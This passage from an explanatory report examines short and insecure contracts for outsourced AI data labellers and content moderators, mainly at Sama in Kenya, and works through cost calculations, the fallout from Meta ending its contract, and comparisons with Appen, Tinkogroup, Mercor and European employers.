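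Some workers organised despite these risks. More than 150 moderators in Nairobi agreed to form a union in 2023. By 2025 Sama had a written policy on freedom of association but had not recognised an independent union. Its managers still ran the meetings where workers could raise concerns. Teleperformance signed an agreement with UNI Global Union in 2022 to respect workers' right to organise, and its moderators in Colombia now have a collective agreement.

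### Effects on health

Moderators' health problems could come from insecure contracts, what they have to watch, low pay or all three. The most detailed figures come from Abdelkadir and colleagues, who surveyed 134 African moderators through online groups of moderators. The respondents came from 12 countries, and 83 had left the work. Nearly all had moderated for Meta or TikTok.

Respondents filled in CORE-10, a standard questionnaire with ten questions about psychological distress over the past week, each scored from zero to four. The average total was 21.9, and 55% of respondents had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. An earlier survey of 160 moderators, mostly in Europe and Asia, had found an average of 10.7.

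Part of that gap may come from who took part. The African survey included many former moderators and no current ones from Meta, and people who were struggling may have been more willing to respond. Among those who had worked on TikTok, former moderators averaged 21.1 and current ones 17.2. The mix of former and current moderators therefore matters, but a difference of 3.9 points is unlikely to explain the whole gap of about 11.

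Abdelkadir and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how much distress varies with one factor when the others in the analysis stay the same. The main results were:

- **Exposure to harmful content.** Distress rose by about 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step scale, from rare exposure to several times a day. Over the whole scale, this comes to about 5.4 points.
- **Work after moderation.** Former moderators who had found other employment scored about 4.1 points lower than those who had not.
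- **Time spent as a moderator.** There was no clear link with distress, although people who had done the job for longer had lower well-being on a separate questionnaire.

The analysis did not include contract length, number of renewals, time spent waiting between contracts or pay, so it can't show whether short contracts made distress worse. The result on later employment fits the idea that losing an income is harmful, but severe distress could also make it harder to find a job. To isolate the effect of the contracts, researchers would have to compare moderators who watched similar material for similar pay but had different contract terms.

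In interviews, former moderators described flashbacks, nightmares and a fear of strangers after seeing violent videos, which continued after they left the job. These problems seem to come from the content, and a permanent contract would not have prevented them. It might have kept some people in the work for longer.

Low pay caused other problems. Several moderators said they couldn't afford a therapist outside the company. A longer contract at the same salary would not have changed this, although steadier income might have made it easier to save.

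Workers such as Mukisa said the approaching end date kept them anxious, so this worry is easier to trace to the contract. The pay they lost while waiting between contracts is another direct effect. Losing the job could be more serious for moderators working abroad, because they often had no savings and depended on their employer to arrange work permits. One said it meant losing everything at once.

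Data labelling can also damage people's health when it involves no violent content. Abbo, an annotator in Uganda, told researchers in the first Fairwork study that her daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800 and that she had worked seven days a week for more than a year. She had back pain, eye problems and blackouts. When she asked for time off, managers told her to leave the project if she wasn't capable. Long hours were the most obvious cause of her symptoms, but she kept working because she could not afford to lose the job.

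WageIndicator surveyed Kenyan data workers during the 2026 layoffs, and six in ten said their work was mentally exhausting. Workers with intense job insecurity were more likely to say so. But some of them worked very long hours on several platforms, so the survey doesn't show how much of the exhaustion came from their contract terms.

The causes can also reinforce each other. Moderators told UNI Global Union that when software blurred disturbing images, they couldn't see enough detail to label them precisely, and their performance scores fell. They often turned the blurring off to meet their targets. Where low scores can prevent a renewal, a short contract adds to this pressure and may lead moderators to see more harmful material in detail. Performance bonuses, which made up as much as half of some moderators' income, can have the same effect even in a permanent job.

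Insecure work can also make it harder to seek treatment. UNI Global Union, which surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers, found that many were afraid to disclose mental health problems in case it affected their job. Moderators in the African study said that what they told company counsellors sometimes reached their managers. Moderators waiting to hear about a new contract therefore had good reason not to ask for help.

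## Why outsourcing firms offer short contracts

Economists usually give three reasons an employer might prefer temporary contracts. If demand falls, the employer can stop paying people sooner. It can also see how new workers perform before committing to them. And workers who need a renewal have a reason to work harder.

An outsourcing firm could have all three reasons at once, but each predicts something different about its contracts:

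| Reason for short contracts | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Passing on the risk that the client cuts work | Contracts match the length of the client's project, and people lose work in groups when a project shrinks |
| Testing new workers | Contracts get longer once a worker has proved reliable |
| Pressing people to work harder | Contracts stay short even for experienced workers on projects that continue |

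### Passing on the risk that the client cuts work

A carmaker with a ramp-down right, which lets it reduce its order mid-contract, might order enough labelling to occupy 100 people for a year, then cut the order to 60 people in month four. The outsourcing firm now has 40 people whose work it can't bill. If the client contract requires notice, a minimum order or a cancellation fee, the carmaker bears some of the cost. Otherwise the firm bears it all, and the amount depends on how long it must keep paying the 40.

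Suppose each worker earns $238 a month, about Sama's lowest salary in Kenya from August 2025, and the project has a 10% chance of ending at the end of each month. If it ends, the firm has no other work to offer but still owes wages until each contract expires.

On a 12-month contract, the firm pays for 12 months whatever happens. The project is certain to run in month 1, has a 90% chance of still running in month 2, an 81% chance in month 3, and so on. The sum of these chances is the expected number of months with work:

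1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹¹ = (1 − 0.9¹²) / 0.1 ≈ 7.176

That leaves 4.824 idle months, which cost the firm about $1,148 per worker.

If the firm uses three-month contracts and renews them only while the project is running, each contract has an expected 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 months of work and 0.29 idle months. The firm always signs the first contract, and has a 73% chance of signing a second, 53% a third and 39% a fourth. On average it signs 2.648 contracts over the year, so it pays 2.648 × 0.29 × $238, or about $183, in wages for idle months.

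The three-month contracts therefore save the firm about $965 per worker. It pays about $263 in wages per billable month, compared with $398 on 12-month contracts. Muldoon and colleagues argue that small differences in unit cost can move a project to the other side of the world. This difference is large, so a firm offering yearly contracts on these terms would struggle to compete with one offering three-month contracts.

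The firm's saving comes entirely out of the worker's pay. A worker on a 12-month contract is sure to earn $2,856 over the year, while one on three-month contracts can expect about $1,891 unless they find another job when the project ends.

Sama had little need to attract staff by taking on this risk itself. Its managers told Muldoon and colleagues that the firm could have around 40,000 applicants at any time. If a firm has to compete for staff, workers would in theory demand higher pay for an insecure job. The firm might then find it cheaper to offer security, since it can spread the risk over many clients and a worker usually has only one job. A firm that depends heavily on one client can't spread the risk very far, though.

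The result depends a lot on how likely the project is to end:

| Chance of ending each month | Idle wages, 12-month contract | Idle wages, three-month contracts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $152 | $27 | $125 |
| 5% | $668 | $113 | $555 |
| 10% | $1,148 | $183 | $965 |

Meta bought work from Sama for about nine years, but one long relationship can include many shorter projects. The risk for a worker on a particular project may therefore have been much higher than the roughly 1% that the nine-year relationship might suggest.

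Clients can also leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. After Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, Scale's other customers worried that Meta might learn about their AI development. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) also cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop working with Scale.

Sama's practices fit this explanation. By 2025 it was matching workers' contracts to projects, and it had earlier promised one-year contracts except for work that a client could cut short. According to Muldoon and colleagues, companies like Sama are well suited to short-term and intermittent work that traditional outsourcing firms might not want. Sama's managers said that, at any given time, about 1,000 people who had already worked on its projects were waiting for new work, and that 2,000 more had completed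 its introductory training. The firm could therefore staff a new project quickly without paying people to wait for it.

Senior managers in Canada and the United States had permanent jobs. Their work probably depended less on any single project, although they may also have had more power to insist on good terms.

This explanation is weaker for one-month contracts. In the example, moving from 12-month to three-month contracts saves $965, but moving from three months to one month saves at most another $183. Workers in 2023 also described series of short contracts on projects that continued, where firms had no immediate loss of work to pass on to them.

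### When the firm can end contracts early

The calculation assumes that the firm owes wages until the contract expires, but redundancy rules often let it stop paying sooner. If the firm can make someone redundant for a total cost of one month's pay, it will do so whenever the contract has more than a month left.

With a 12-month contract, the project has a 69% chance of ending at least a month before the contract does, so the expected cost falls from $1,148 to about $163. With three-month contracts, the expected cost falls from $183 to about $120. Short contracts now save the firm only a little over $40 per worker a year.

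Making workers redundant may cost a firm more than the redundancy payment. The firm has to follow a procedure, and workers may challenge the redundancies in court, as Sama's moderators did in 2023. Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026) reports a ruling that Kenyan employers must prove that a job has become unnecessary. If redundancy becomes slower or riskier, firms have more reason to use contracts that simply expire.

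Short contracts also cost firms money, because workers may leave for steadier jobs and their replacements need training. Sama's ten-day introductory course, AI101, paid trainees $5 a day, so the stipend alone came to $50. New workers are also likely to be slower and make more mistakes at first. If replacing a worker costs a month's pay, the saving of about $40 disappears once short contracts cause 18 extra departures a year for every 100 workers. If the firm could not make workers redundant, the saving would be $965, enough to cover about four extra departures per worker.

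Sama could call back people it had already trained from its bench, the pool of workers waiting for new work. This probably kept replacement costs down, although workers who found other jobs while they waited might not return.

So the financial case for short contracts is strong if the firm must otherwise pay people until their contracts end, but fairly weak if it can make them redundant cheaply. Sama made workers redundant in 2023 and 2026, so a yearly contract would probably have cost it less than $1,148 in idle wages. The risk of a lawsuit could still have made it reluctant to rely on redundancies.

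### Testing workers before committing to them

A manager can't tell from an application how accurately someone will draw outlines around pedestrians after eight hours at a screen. Suppose one new labeller in five is unsuitable and the firm discovers this after a month. If the firm had to pay the rest of a 12-month contract, it would lose 11 months' wages on each unsuitable recruit, or about $524 per person hired. With a three-month first contract, it would lose about $95 per person hired.

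But a long contract with a probation period, like the one-year contract at Teleperformance, can serve the same purpose more cheaply. With 15 days' notice, the average loss in this example would be only about $24.

The need to test workers also becomes a weaker reason for short contracts over time, because by the third or fourth renewal a manager has months of accuracy scores. Another short contract might make sense when someone moves to a very different task, since a person who labels street scenes well could be bad at checking chatbot transcripts. But this would not explain repeated one-month contracts on the same project.

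Contracts at Sama didn't reliably get longer with experience. Mukisa was still on one-month contracts after nearly five years, and another worker went from yearly contracts to a one-week contract. It wasn't unusual for workers to stay a long time. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) cites research that put average tenure among Sama's delivery-centre workers at 25 months in 2020.

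Sama had other ways to assess people before giving them regular work. Applicants took the AI101 course, and some managers preferred university graduates because they learned the work faster. One manager in Gulu, in northern Uganda, said the centre had stopped hiring people without degrees. This was hard to reconcile with Sama's stated aim of hiring disadvantaged people, but it reduced the need to test people through an employment contract.

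The company had a different reason for wanting jobs to be temporary. Vota writes that it presented itself as a first step into formal employment and told a 2017 meeting in New York that it wanted workers to move on within two years. By 2023, managers told Muldoon and colleagues that the target was three to four years and that many people stayed longer. A plan for people to leave after two years could justify a two-year contract, but it's hard to see why it would require one-month contracts.

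Testing may therefore explain a short first contract, but it does little to explain the long series of renewals at Sama.

### Using renewal to make people work harder

Efficiency-wage theory, a standard part of labour economics, starts from the idea that people work harder when they have a job worth keeping. In a simple version, a worker keeps up the pace if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *c* is what the worker would gain by easing off, *p* is the extra chance of losing the job as a result, and *L* is the value of what they would lose. A short contract can raise *p* because a manager can drop someone at the next renewal without going through a dismissal procedure. It also brings the possible loss closer, so the worker may take it more seriously.

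The loss could be large at Sama. One senior manager estimated that it paid 10–15% more than other outsourcing firms in the area, and some workers were also supporting parents and siblings. Vota describes a trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, with the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. They randomly assigned 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's course to different groups. Those who received the training and a referral to Sama's delivery centre earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower.

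People who received the same training without a referral had no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years. This suggests that access to the job mattered much more than the course, so losing the job could be costly even for someone who kept the skills. But the trial didn't test contract length, so it can't show whether people would have worked less hard on longer contracts.

Workers' accounts give more direct evidence of pressure. The Fairwork studies found that managers used renewal dates to discipline people and that some workers accepted unpaid overtime in the hope of staying. An interviewee told Muldoon and colleagues that managers answered complaints about fatigue by reminding workers that "if the client pulls out you are out of a job".

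This pressure weakens when renewal depends less on workers' effort. If a project has a 10% chance of ending each month, someone on a three-month contract has a 27% chance of seeing it end by the renewal date, however well they work. Tired workers may also make more mistakes, and one described feeling like "a walking zombie". Mistakes matter when the client is paying for accuracy.

A ramp-down can restore some of the link between effort and keeping the job. When a client cuts an order from 100 people to 60, the firm can use its rankings to choose which 40 leave. Working harder can't save the project, but it may move a worker above someone else in the rankings. This would explain why people at Sama skipped lunch when they expected a cut.

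It is harder to show that Sama chose short contracts to control workers. Its top managers said they hadn't known how common one-month contracts were. Local managers might have started using short contracts because the work was uncertain, then found that the contracts also made workers easier to control. Muldoon and colleagues found that many managers enforced strict discipline because they believed clients would demand it.

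Uncertain demand best explains Sama's reluctance to offer permanent jobs. Pressure on workers better explains one-month contracts on continuing projects, although there is stronger evidence that managers used renewals to pressure workers than that they designed the contracts for that purpose.

### Meta's exit and Sama's liquidation

The Swedish newspaper articles about Meta's smart glasses came out in late February 2026. Data-protection authorities in Britain and Kenya began looking into the matter. Meta said it paused its work with Sama while it investigated, and it ended the contract less than two months after the articles appeared.

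Sama issued the redundancy notice on 16 April. *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (Tech-ish, 2026) reported that the Meta engagement was due to end later that month. *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (Kamau, 2026) reported that the redundancies would take effect at the end of April, which would have given workers about two weeks' notice. The Next Web reported only six days. Both notice periods could be right if some people had to leave before the Meta work formally finished.

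The headline of Kamau's article calls Sama a content moderator, but the redundancies mainly affected its labelling operation. The lawsuits over its earlier moderation work were still going on.

Meta blamed Sama's standards, but Sama said Meta had never told it of any failure to meet them, according to a BBC report republished by SigmaLive. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, a petitioner in the moderators' case, had spoken to people on the smart-glasses project. He said the standards in question were "standards of secrecy" and believed Meta wanted to stop workers from talking about what they saw.

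The timing fits both Wambalo's account and Meta's. A company could reasonably leave a supplier after a privacy investigation, but it could also use the investigation as an excuse to punish people for speaking publicly. In its statement to the BBC, Meta did not respond to the allegation of retaliation. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing what Meta's investigation found and whether Meta had raised concerns with Sama before the articles appeared.

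Sama presented the redundancies as a normal change in client demand. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, told Capital FM that "client programs evolve" and that this was standard in the industry. Sama offered affected workers counselling and help with the transition, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Sama also said it would continue labelling data and evaluating AI models.

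News of Sama's liquidation came about seven months later, on 9 November. Perrigo reported in TIME that a letter to the firm's creditors blamed lawsuits.

Meta and Sama had been in court since 2022. The Associated Press (2026) reported in April that former moderators were seeking $1.6 billion over low pay, long hours and inadequate mental health support. Sama had defended its practices, saying it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes another case against both companies, for roughly $28 million at the exchange rate implied by Sama's 2025 salary figures.

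These are the amounts workers asked for, and the larger case was still undecided in April. But even an undecided case brings legal bills and may make clients or lenders wary, so the lawsuits could well have contributed to Sama's closure, as the firm said.

Losing Meta as a client must also have harmed Sama. In 2023 Sama had between 2,000 and 4,000 employees at its East African centres. If it was still that size in 2026, the redundancies cut its workforce there by between 28% and 55%. Losing this much work would have left Sama with less money to defend itself in court, so the lawsuits and the loss of Meta could each have made the other harder to survive.

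allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* describes Kenya's whole outsourcing sector as dependent on a small number of global technology clients. Vota argues that development organisations overlooked this risk. The Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, supported outsourcing as a way to reduce poverty without putting a price on the danger that a client would leave.

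### Would longer contracts have saved the jobs?

Longer contracts would probably not have saved most of the 1,108 jobs once Meta left. But they could have given the workers more money or more time to look for other work, depending on what the contracts guaranteed.

Consider a labeller who earns $238 a month and whose work for Meta stops on 30 April:

| Contract | What happens to the job | Pay after 30 April |
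|---|---|---|
| One month, ending 30 April | The contract expires | None |
| One year, ending 31 October, with redundancy allowed | Sama makes the worker redundant | Any remaining notice pay and severance |
| One year, ending 31 October, with wages guaranteed | There is no work, but the contract continues | Six months' wages, or $1,428 |
| Permanent | Sama makes the worker redundant | Any remaining notice pay and severance |

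The worker has nothing to label after April in any of these cases. A permanent contract may increase severance if it depends on length of service, but it doesn't require Meta to keep buying the work. Whether wages are guaranteed matters more than whether the contract is permanent or lasts one year.

Guaranteeing six months' wages to all 1,108 people at $238 a month each would have cost about $1.58 million, compared with about $264,000 for one month. The guarantee might also have been unreliable, because Sama was liquidating by November and a worker with unpaid wages would have had to claim them from a company that already owed money to others.

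The redundancy notices suggest that many of the workers still had time left on their contracts, since an employer wouldn't normally need to make workers redundant if their contracts were about to expire. But reports differ on how Sama's contract with Meta ended. Kamau writes both that Meta terminated it and that Meta decided not to renew it, and allAfrica reports that Sama failed to secure an extension. Sama had been matching workers' contracts to projects, so if the Meta contract had reached its end date, the workers' contracts that matched it would have ended at about the same time.

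A firm can also dismiss someone during a contract of any length. In 2019, Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung after he led an attempt to unionise its Facebook moderators. According to TIME's reporting, which Vota cites, Sama wrote in the dismissal letter that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. A longer contract would not have settled whether Sama had a valid reason.

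Having other work to move people to would have done more to protect their jobs. When Sama stopped working for OpenAI in early 2022, most of the roughly three dozen people on the project moved to other, lower-paid work, and the rest lost their jobs. Finding other work for 1,108 people at once would have been much harder.

Finding work elsewhere may have been difficult too. Some former Sama workers in Atkin and Schoar's trial still had higher earnings after they left the firm, which suggests other employers valued their experience. But the trial didn't randomise who left, so those who did may have had the best prospects. They also left one at a time, as Vota points out, and Sama was hiring during the study. In 2026, more than a thousand people with similar skills had to look for work in the same city at about the same time.

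If Meta's contract had required it to give Sama three months' payment after ending the work, that money could have covered wages while Sama looked for other clients. In the earlier example, three months of paid notice from the client would reduce the expected cost of a 12-month employment contract from $1,148 to about $684, even if the firm couldn't make anyone redundant. Clients would then pay for some of the flexibility they now get from ramp-down rights, and firms would find it easier to offer yearly contracts.

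## Freelance and outsourced work in other firms and countries

Other firms also leave data workers unpaid when a client has no work for them, but not always through short contracts. At one large site in the Philippines, the contracts have no end date.

### Project contracts at Appen

Appen, a listed company founded in Australia, sells labelled data to clients including Amazon, Salesforce and Nvidia. It has a large pool of remote freelancers, as well as employees at several sites. Fairwork assessed the site in Imus, near Manila, between September 2024 and October 2025. About 1,400 people did data work there when the study began. Some tagged photos of bags and shoes, and others moderated explicit material.

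Appen let the researchers visit and emailed their invitation to everyone at the site. The researchers received 129 usable survey responses, from about 9% of the workforce, and interviewed 14 people.

The contracts list the conditions under which a project ends, but give no date. Appen puts part of the team on "Mandatory Time Off" when a client sends less work, and the whole team when the project finishes. Workers get no pay or benefits while they wait for another project, which Appen doesn't guarantee. This is much like the bench at Sama, except that Appen can also stop people's pay while their project is still running. Fairwork gave Appen no points for contracts, partly for this reason. Fairwork (2025) gave Sama one point.

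Appen's managers said that the time off usually lasted a week at most. Marites (not her real name), who has worked there on and off for nearly six years, had sometimes waited for months. Both accounts could be accurate. If a group of workers had nine one-week stoppages and one 12-week stoppage, most stoppages would be short, but the long one would account for 12 of the 21 weeks without pay.

Workers at the site earn about 16,223 pesos ($278) a month. A week off costs them about 3,700 pesos, or 23% of a month's pay, and two months off would cost about $556. In a survey, 57% of respondents worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs.

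Marites, an annotator, once got a week's notice that a project was ending. Workers told Fairwork that they didn't know how managers decided who moved to a new project and who went on time off. Carlos, another annotator, described favouritism and said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining. One interviewee reported that when workers said they couldn't handle the workload, managers replied, "The client is the client; they pay us."

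Nearly half of the respondents had worked for Appen for three years or more, and the firm had not offered them permanent contracts. Managers described offering them as a goal for the near future. The survey went to people then employed at the site, so it would have missed anyone who went on time off and never came back. That probably makes typical tenure look longer than it is.

Moderators can also lose access to counselling soon after a project ends. Appen provides it for two weeks after they leave, whereas UNI Global Union recommends at least 24 months because the effects of disturbing material can appear late.

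### Equidem's interviews in four countries

The human rights organisation Equidem looked at a wider range of firms. Its report *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 moderators and labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Some accounts give the number as 116. According to Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Equidem "engaged with" 116 workers and interviewed 113 of them, between August and October 2024. It is unclear what the other three contributed.

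The sources also list different countries. Altiorem names only Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, but its summary includes a worker in Ghana, so Equidem's list, which adds Ghana, is probably right. Du and Okolo give a third figure, 76 workers from Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. This may be the same sample without the Philippines, in which case Equidem interviewed 37 people there.

Of the 113 workers, 42 worked for outsourcing firms hired by Meta, 24 for firms hired by ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and 17 for firms hired by OpenAI. If nobody was counted twice, the remaining 30 worked for firms with other clients.

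Equidem found that firms often hired people on short-term contracts or without any contract. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms allege* reports that some worked project by project for an hourly rate. The centre also lists "forced periods of employment without pay", which could mean waits like those at Sama and Appen, or unpaid work. Neither summary gives the number of people on each kind of contract, so the study is evidence that short-term and informal hiring exists in several countries, but it can't be used to estimate how common such hiring is.

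GIZ reports a similar pattern in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where many data workers have short-term or "micro-contracts" and no written terms. It does not give figures either.

Equidem's case study of Remotasks, Scale AI's labelling platform, describes workers in Kenya who were dismissed abruptly and worked unpaid overtime to meet client targets they hadn't been told about. Remotasks replied that it had safety measures, including an anonymous hotline, and was making improvements. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims about its suppliers. ByteDance didn't respond.

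The interviews also show that workers can lose most of their pay without losing their jobs. A moderator in Ghana said that his bonus made up 72% of his income. If he missed his targets and lost the whole bonus, he would have 28% of his usual pay, however long his contract was. Equidem wants firms to limit bonuses to 25% of total pay, so that a worker who lost the whole bonus would keep at least three quarters.

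### CloudFactory's new contracts

WageIndicator links CloudFactory's three- and six-month contracts in Kenya to two years of publicity by the Data Labelers Association, but doesn't say what contracts the firm offered before. If a three-month contract is an improvement, the earlier ones must have been shorter or less formal.

The new contracts are similar in length to Sama's. Their value to workers depends on whether CloudFactory renews them while a project continues and whether it keeps paying people if the client leaves before a contract expires. WageIndicator doesn't report either.

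### Open-ended and in-house jobs in Europe

The clearest examples of outsourced moderation jobs with no end date come from Portugal. Two adverts on the website of Germany's federal employment agency, the Arbeitsagentur, are for moderators on a TikTok project in Lisbon. *Social Media Content Moderator (m,f)* is for speakers of Danish, Polish or Czech, and *Italian Social Media Content Moderator (m,f)* is for Italian speakers. Both list the job as full-time and "unbefristet" (with no fixed end). The employer is an outsourcing firm, so outsourcing doesn't always lead to fixed-term contracts.

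An advert is weaker evidence than a signed contract, particularly when a recruiter has placed it for the employer. The Italian advert offers five start dates within four weeks. The project may have been growing quickly, or the firm may have been replacing people who left, so it's hard to say how long people usually stay in these open-ended jobs.

TikTok employed its moderators in Berlin directly. Wahmkow and Kerr reported in *Germany* (August 2025) that TikTok planned to close the whole team and give its work to AI and outside contractors. About 150 people stood to lose their jobs. *Germany's TikTok moderators laid off for AI demand compensation* (Lomax, 2025) describes a four-day strike in September for three years' severance pay and longer notice periods.

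The moderators who worked directly for the platform still lost their jobs, but their dispute was with the company that had made the decision, whereas Sama's workers had no contract with Meta.

Some outsourced moderators in Europe are migrants whose visas depend on their jobs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Europe*. Researchers held focus groups with moderators, including people working for Accenture and Telus in Germany, and workers' accounts included the phrase "contractually blackmailed". An open-ended contract would mean fewer fixed end dates for such a worker, but they could still lose the right to stay if they were dismissed. Most people who answer the Lisbon adverts will probably be EU citizens, who can work in Portugal without a permit.

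### Contractors at Tinkogroup

Freelancers have no employment contract to renew, but some work for one company for years. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) examined Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with about 55 remote workers, mainly in Ukraine. Tinkogroup classes them all as independent contractors, although they typically work 30 to 40 hours a week. The company forwarded the invitation to Fairwork's survey, which 23 workers completed, and eight also gave interviews.

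New recruits at Tinkogroup spend two months as trainees under a verbal agreement. The company pays them and has them sign a confidentiality agreement, but gives them no written terms on pay, duties or termination.

Workers then receive a written contract. Two of the contract's documents, the services agreement and the statement of work, allowed Tinkogroup to end the arrangement "for any reason". During the assessment, Tinkogroup removed the phrase from the statement of work but left it in the services agreement, so the change may give workers little protection. The company also confirmed that it would pay for work done up to the last day and that nobody would be liable for unfinished work. Workers get no sick pay or paid holiday.

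People who had worked for Tinkogroup for more than three years were still contractors. The company now lets them request a review of their status, but it doesn't have to approve the request and can withdraw the policy at any time.

Average earnings were about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, nearly twice Ukraine's minimum wage but below estimates of a living wage. Workers generally described managers as supportive and said pay came on time. Their arrangement may well have been steadier in practice than a one-month contract at Sama, but they had no guarantee that it would continue, and most depended heavily on the income.

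### Hiring by WhatsApp in Kenya

Some labellers in Kenya have even less about their employment in writing. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025), an investigation for the news site Rest of World, describes a man called Ken at his laptop at three in the morning, watching clips of waves and yoga poses over and over to decide whether they are in slow motion.

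The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which summarises the investigation, says that Chinese AI companies find workers like him through WhatsApp and give them no contracts. The workers, many of them students, work shifts of up to 12 hours for as little as 700 shillings (about $5.42). At that rate, a worker would need 44 shifts to earn Sama's lowest monthly salary.

Work without a contract has no expiry date or renewals, and it ends if the messages stop. The worker may also find it hard to prove who the employer was, which matters if a payment doesn't arrive.

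### Mercor's offer of similar work for less pay

Mercor, an American company that supplies people to train AI models, had more than 5,000 contractors on a Meta project called Musen at the project's peak. According to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), the project ended on 11 November 2025, when Mercor told contractors that it was closing because of "project scope changes". Several contractors told Business Insider that they had recently heard it would run until the end of the year (*An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*).

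Soon afterwards, Mercor offered them places on a project called Nova. Nova paid $16 an hour, 24% less than the $21 Musen had paid. A contractor who accepted said the tasks were the same. Another worker said Mercor had earlier replaced a different project with a similar one paying $10 an hour less.

In its email, Mercor explained the lower rate by saying that Nova would offer steadier work and let people work more hours each week. That could in principle leave someone better off. A contractor who worked 25 hours a week on Musen earned $525, and would earn more than that on Nova by working 33 hours. But the eight extra hours would bring in almost no extra money, and Mercor didn't guarantee them in the passages that Business Insider quotes. Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, interprets the offer as more work for less pay. His article relies on Business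 Insider's reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the contractors' accounts.

Mercor called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which details were wrong. It also said it always told people the work was temporary and project-based. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint that the company had given contractors a later end date. Some contractors wanted to boycott Nova but said they couldn't afford to.

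Mercor could change its pay rate by closing one project and opening another, whereas an employer would normally need a worker's agreement to cut the wage during a three-month employment contract.

Lawyers are now contesting whether Mercor's workers really are contractors. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports a case filed in Texas in May on behalf of more than 30,000 people. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge to send the case to private arbitration. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a similar case in California, according to the law firm blog post *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

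Winning such a case could bring workers benefits and payroll tax contributions. It would do less to make their jobs last longer, because most employees in the United States can also lose their jobs without notice.

Clients could set conditions on how long the work lasts, as some already do for pay. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that its suppliers must pay data labellers at least $16 an hour, and OpenAI said it had rules on safety, fair pay and discrimination. Neither mentioned a minimum period of work or notice. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association is campaigning for a code of conduct that would include an employment contract.

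### Why no end date can mean less security

A permanent employee in Lisbon and a freelancer on an online platform both have jobs with no end date, but the freelancer has no guarantee of work.

One way to compare freelance work, short contracts and permanent jobs is by the pay a worker would still receive if the client left today. For example, three people might each earn $300 a month. The first is a freelancer, the second has a three-month contract with guaranteed wages, and the third has a permanent job with two months' notice.

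| Pay still guaranteed | Start of the three months | Halfway | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Three-month contract | $900 | $450 | $0 |
| Permanent job, two months' notice | $600 | $600 | $600 |

On average over the three months, the fixed-term employee has $450 in guaranteed pay. More generally, a contract of *T* months at a monthly wage *w* guarantees an average of *wT*/2, and an open-ended job with *n* months' notice guarantees *wn*. The open-ended job therefore guarantees more when *n* is greater than *T*/2, here a month and a half. Freelancers usually have no notice period, so their *n* is zero.

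If the employer could make the fixed-term employee redundant with one month's notice and no severance, that employee would never be guaranteed more than $300.

Workers can also get fewer tasks without anyone ending the arrangement. In a survey described in BMZ Digital's *What if decent work was universal?*, about 80% of people doing small online tasks said a lack of available tasks limited their work. UNI Global Union spoke to two moderators whose software let them switch off the most disturbing material. When they did, they often received few or no tasks, and the system counted them as inactive and didn't pay them.

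People can have a contract with Mercor but little paid work, judging by the company's own figures. In October 2025, it said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each. Its chief executive put the average rate at $95 an hour. At that rate, $50 pays for about half an hour of work. Even at Musen's $21 an hour, it would pay for less than two and a half hours. These estimates are approximate because the average rate may not be weighted by hours worked, but most of the 30,000 can't have been working full-time.

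Freelancers can protect themselves by working for several companies, which is harder for an employee with a nine-hour day at one office. Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 577 people in nine European countries who did small data tasks online. Of these, 59% used only one platform, and the other 41% used an average of 3.4.

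Many of the Europeans also had other sources of financial security. About a third (34%) had a permanent salaried job as their main employment, and fewer than a fifth depended mainly on platforms. Three quarters earned less than €50 a month from the tasks, so they would lose little income when no tasks were available. The same hiring arrangement can be much riskier for someone at Tinkogroup or in Nairobi who pays the rent with this work.

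### A survey of Kenyan data workers during the 2026 layoffs

The 57 people who answered the survey by WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association were about 27 years old on average. The preliminary results don't separate respondents at outsourcing firms from those on platforms.

In the month before the survey, men earned an average of 26,107 shillings from their main firm or platform and women earned 21,850. Both figures are below Sama's lowest salary of 30,805 shillings, set the previous August, but they cover different numbers of hours. After WageIndicator adjusted for hours, 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, which suggests that the men's higher earnings came partly from longer hours.

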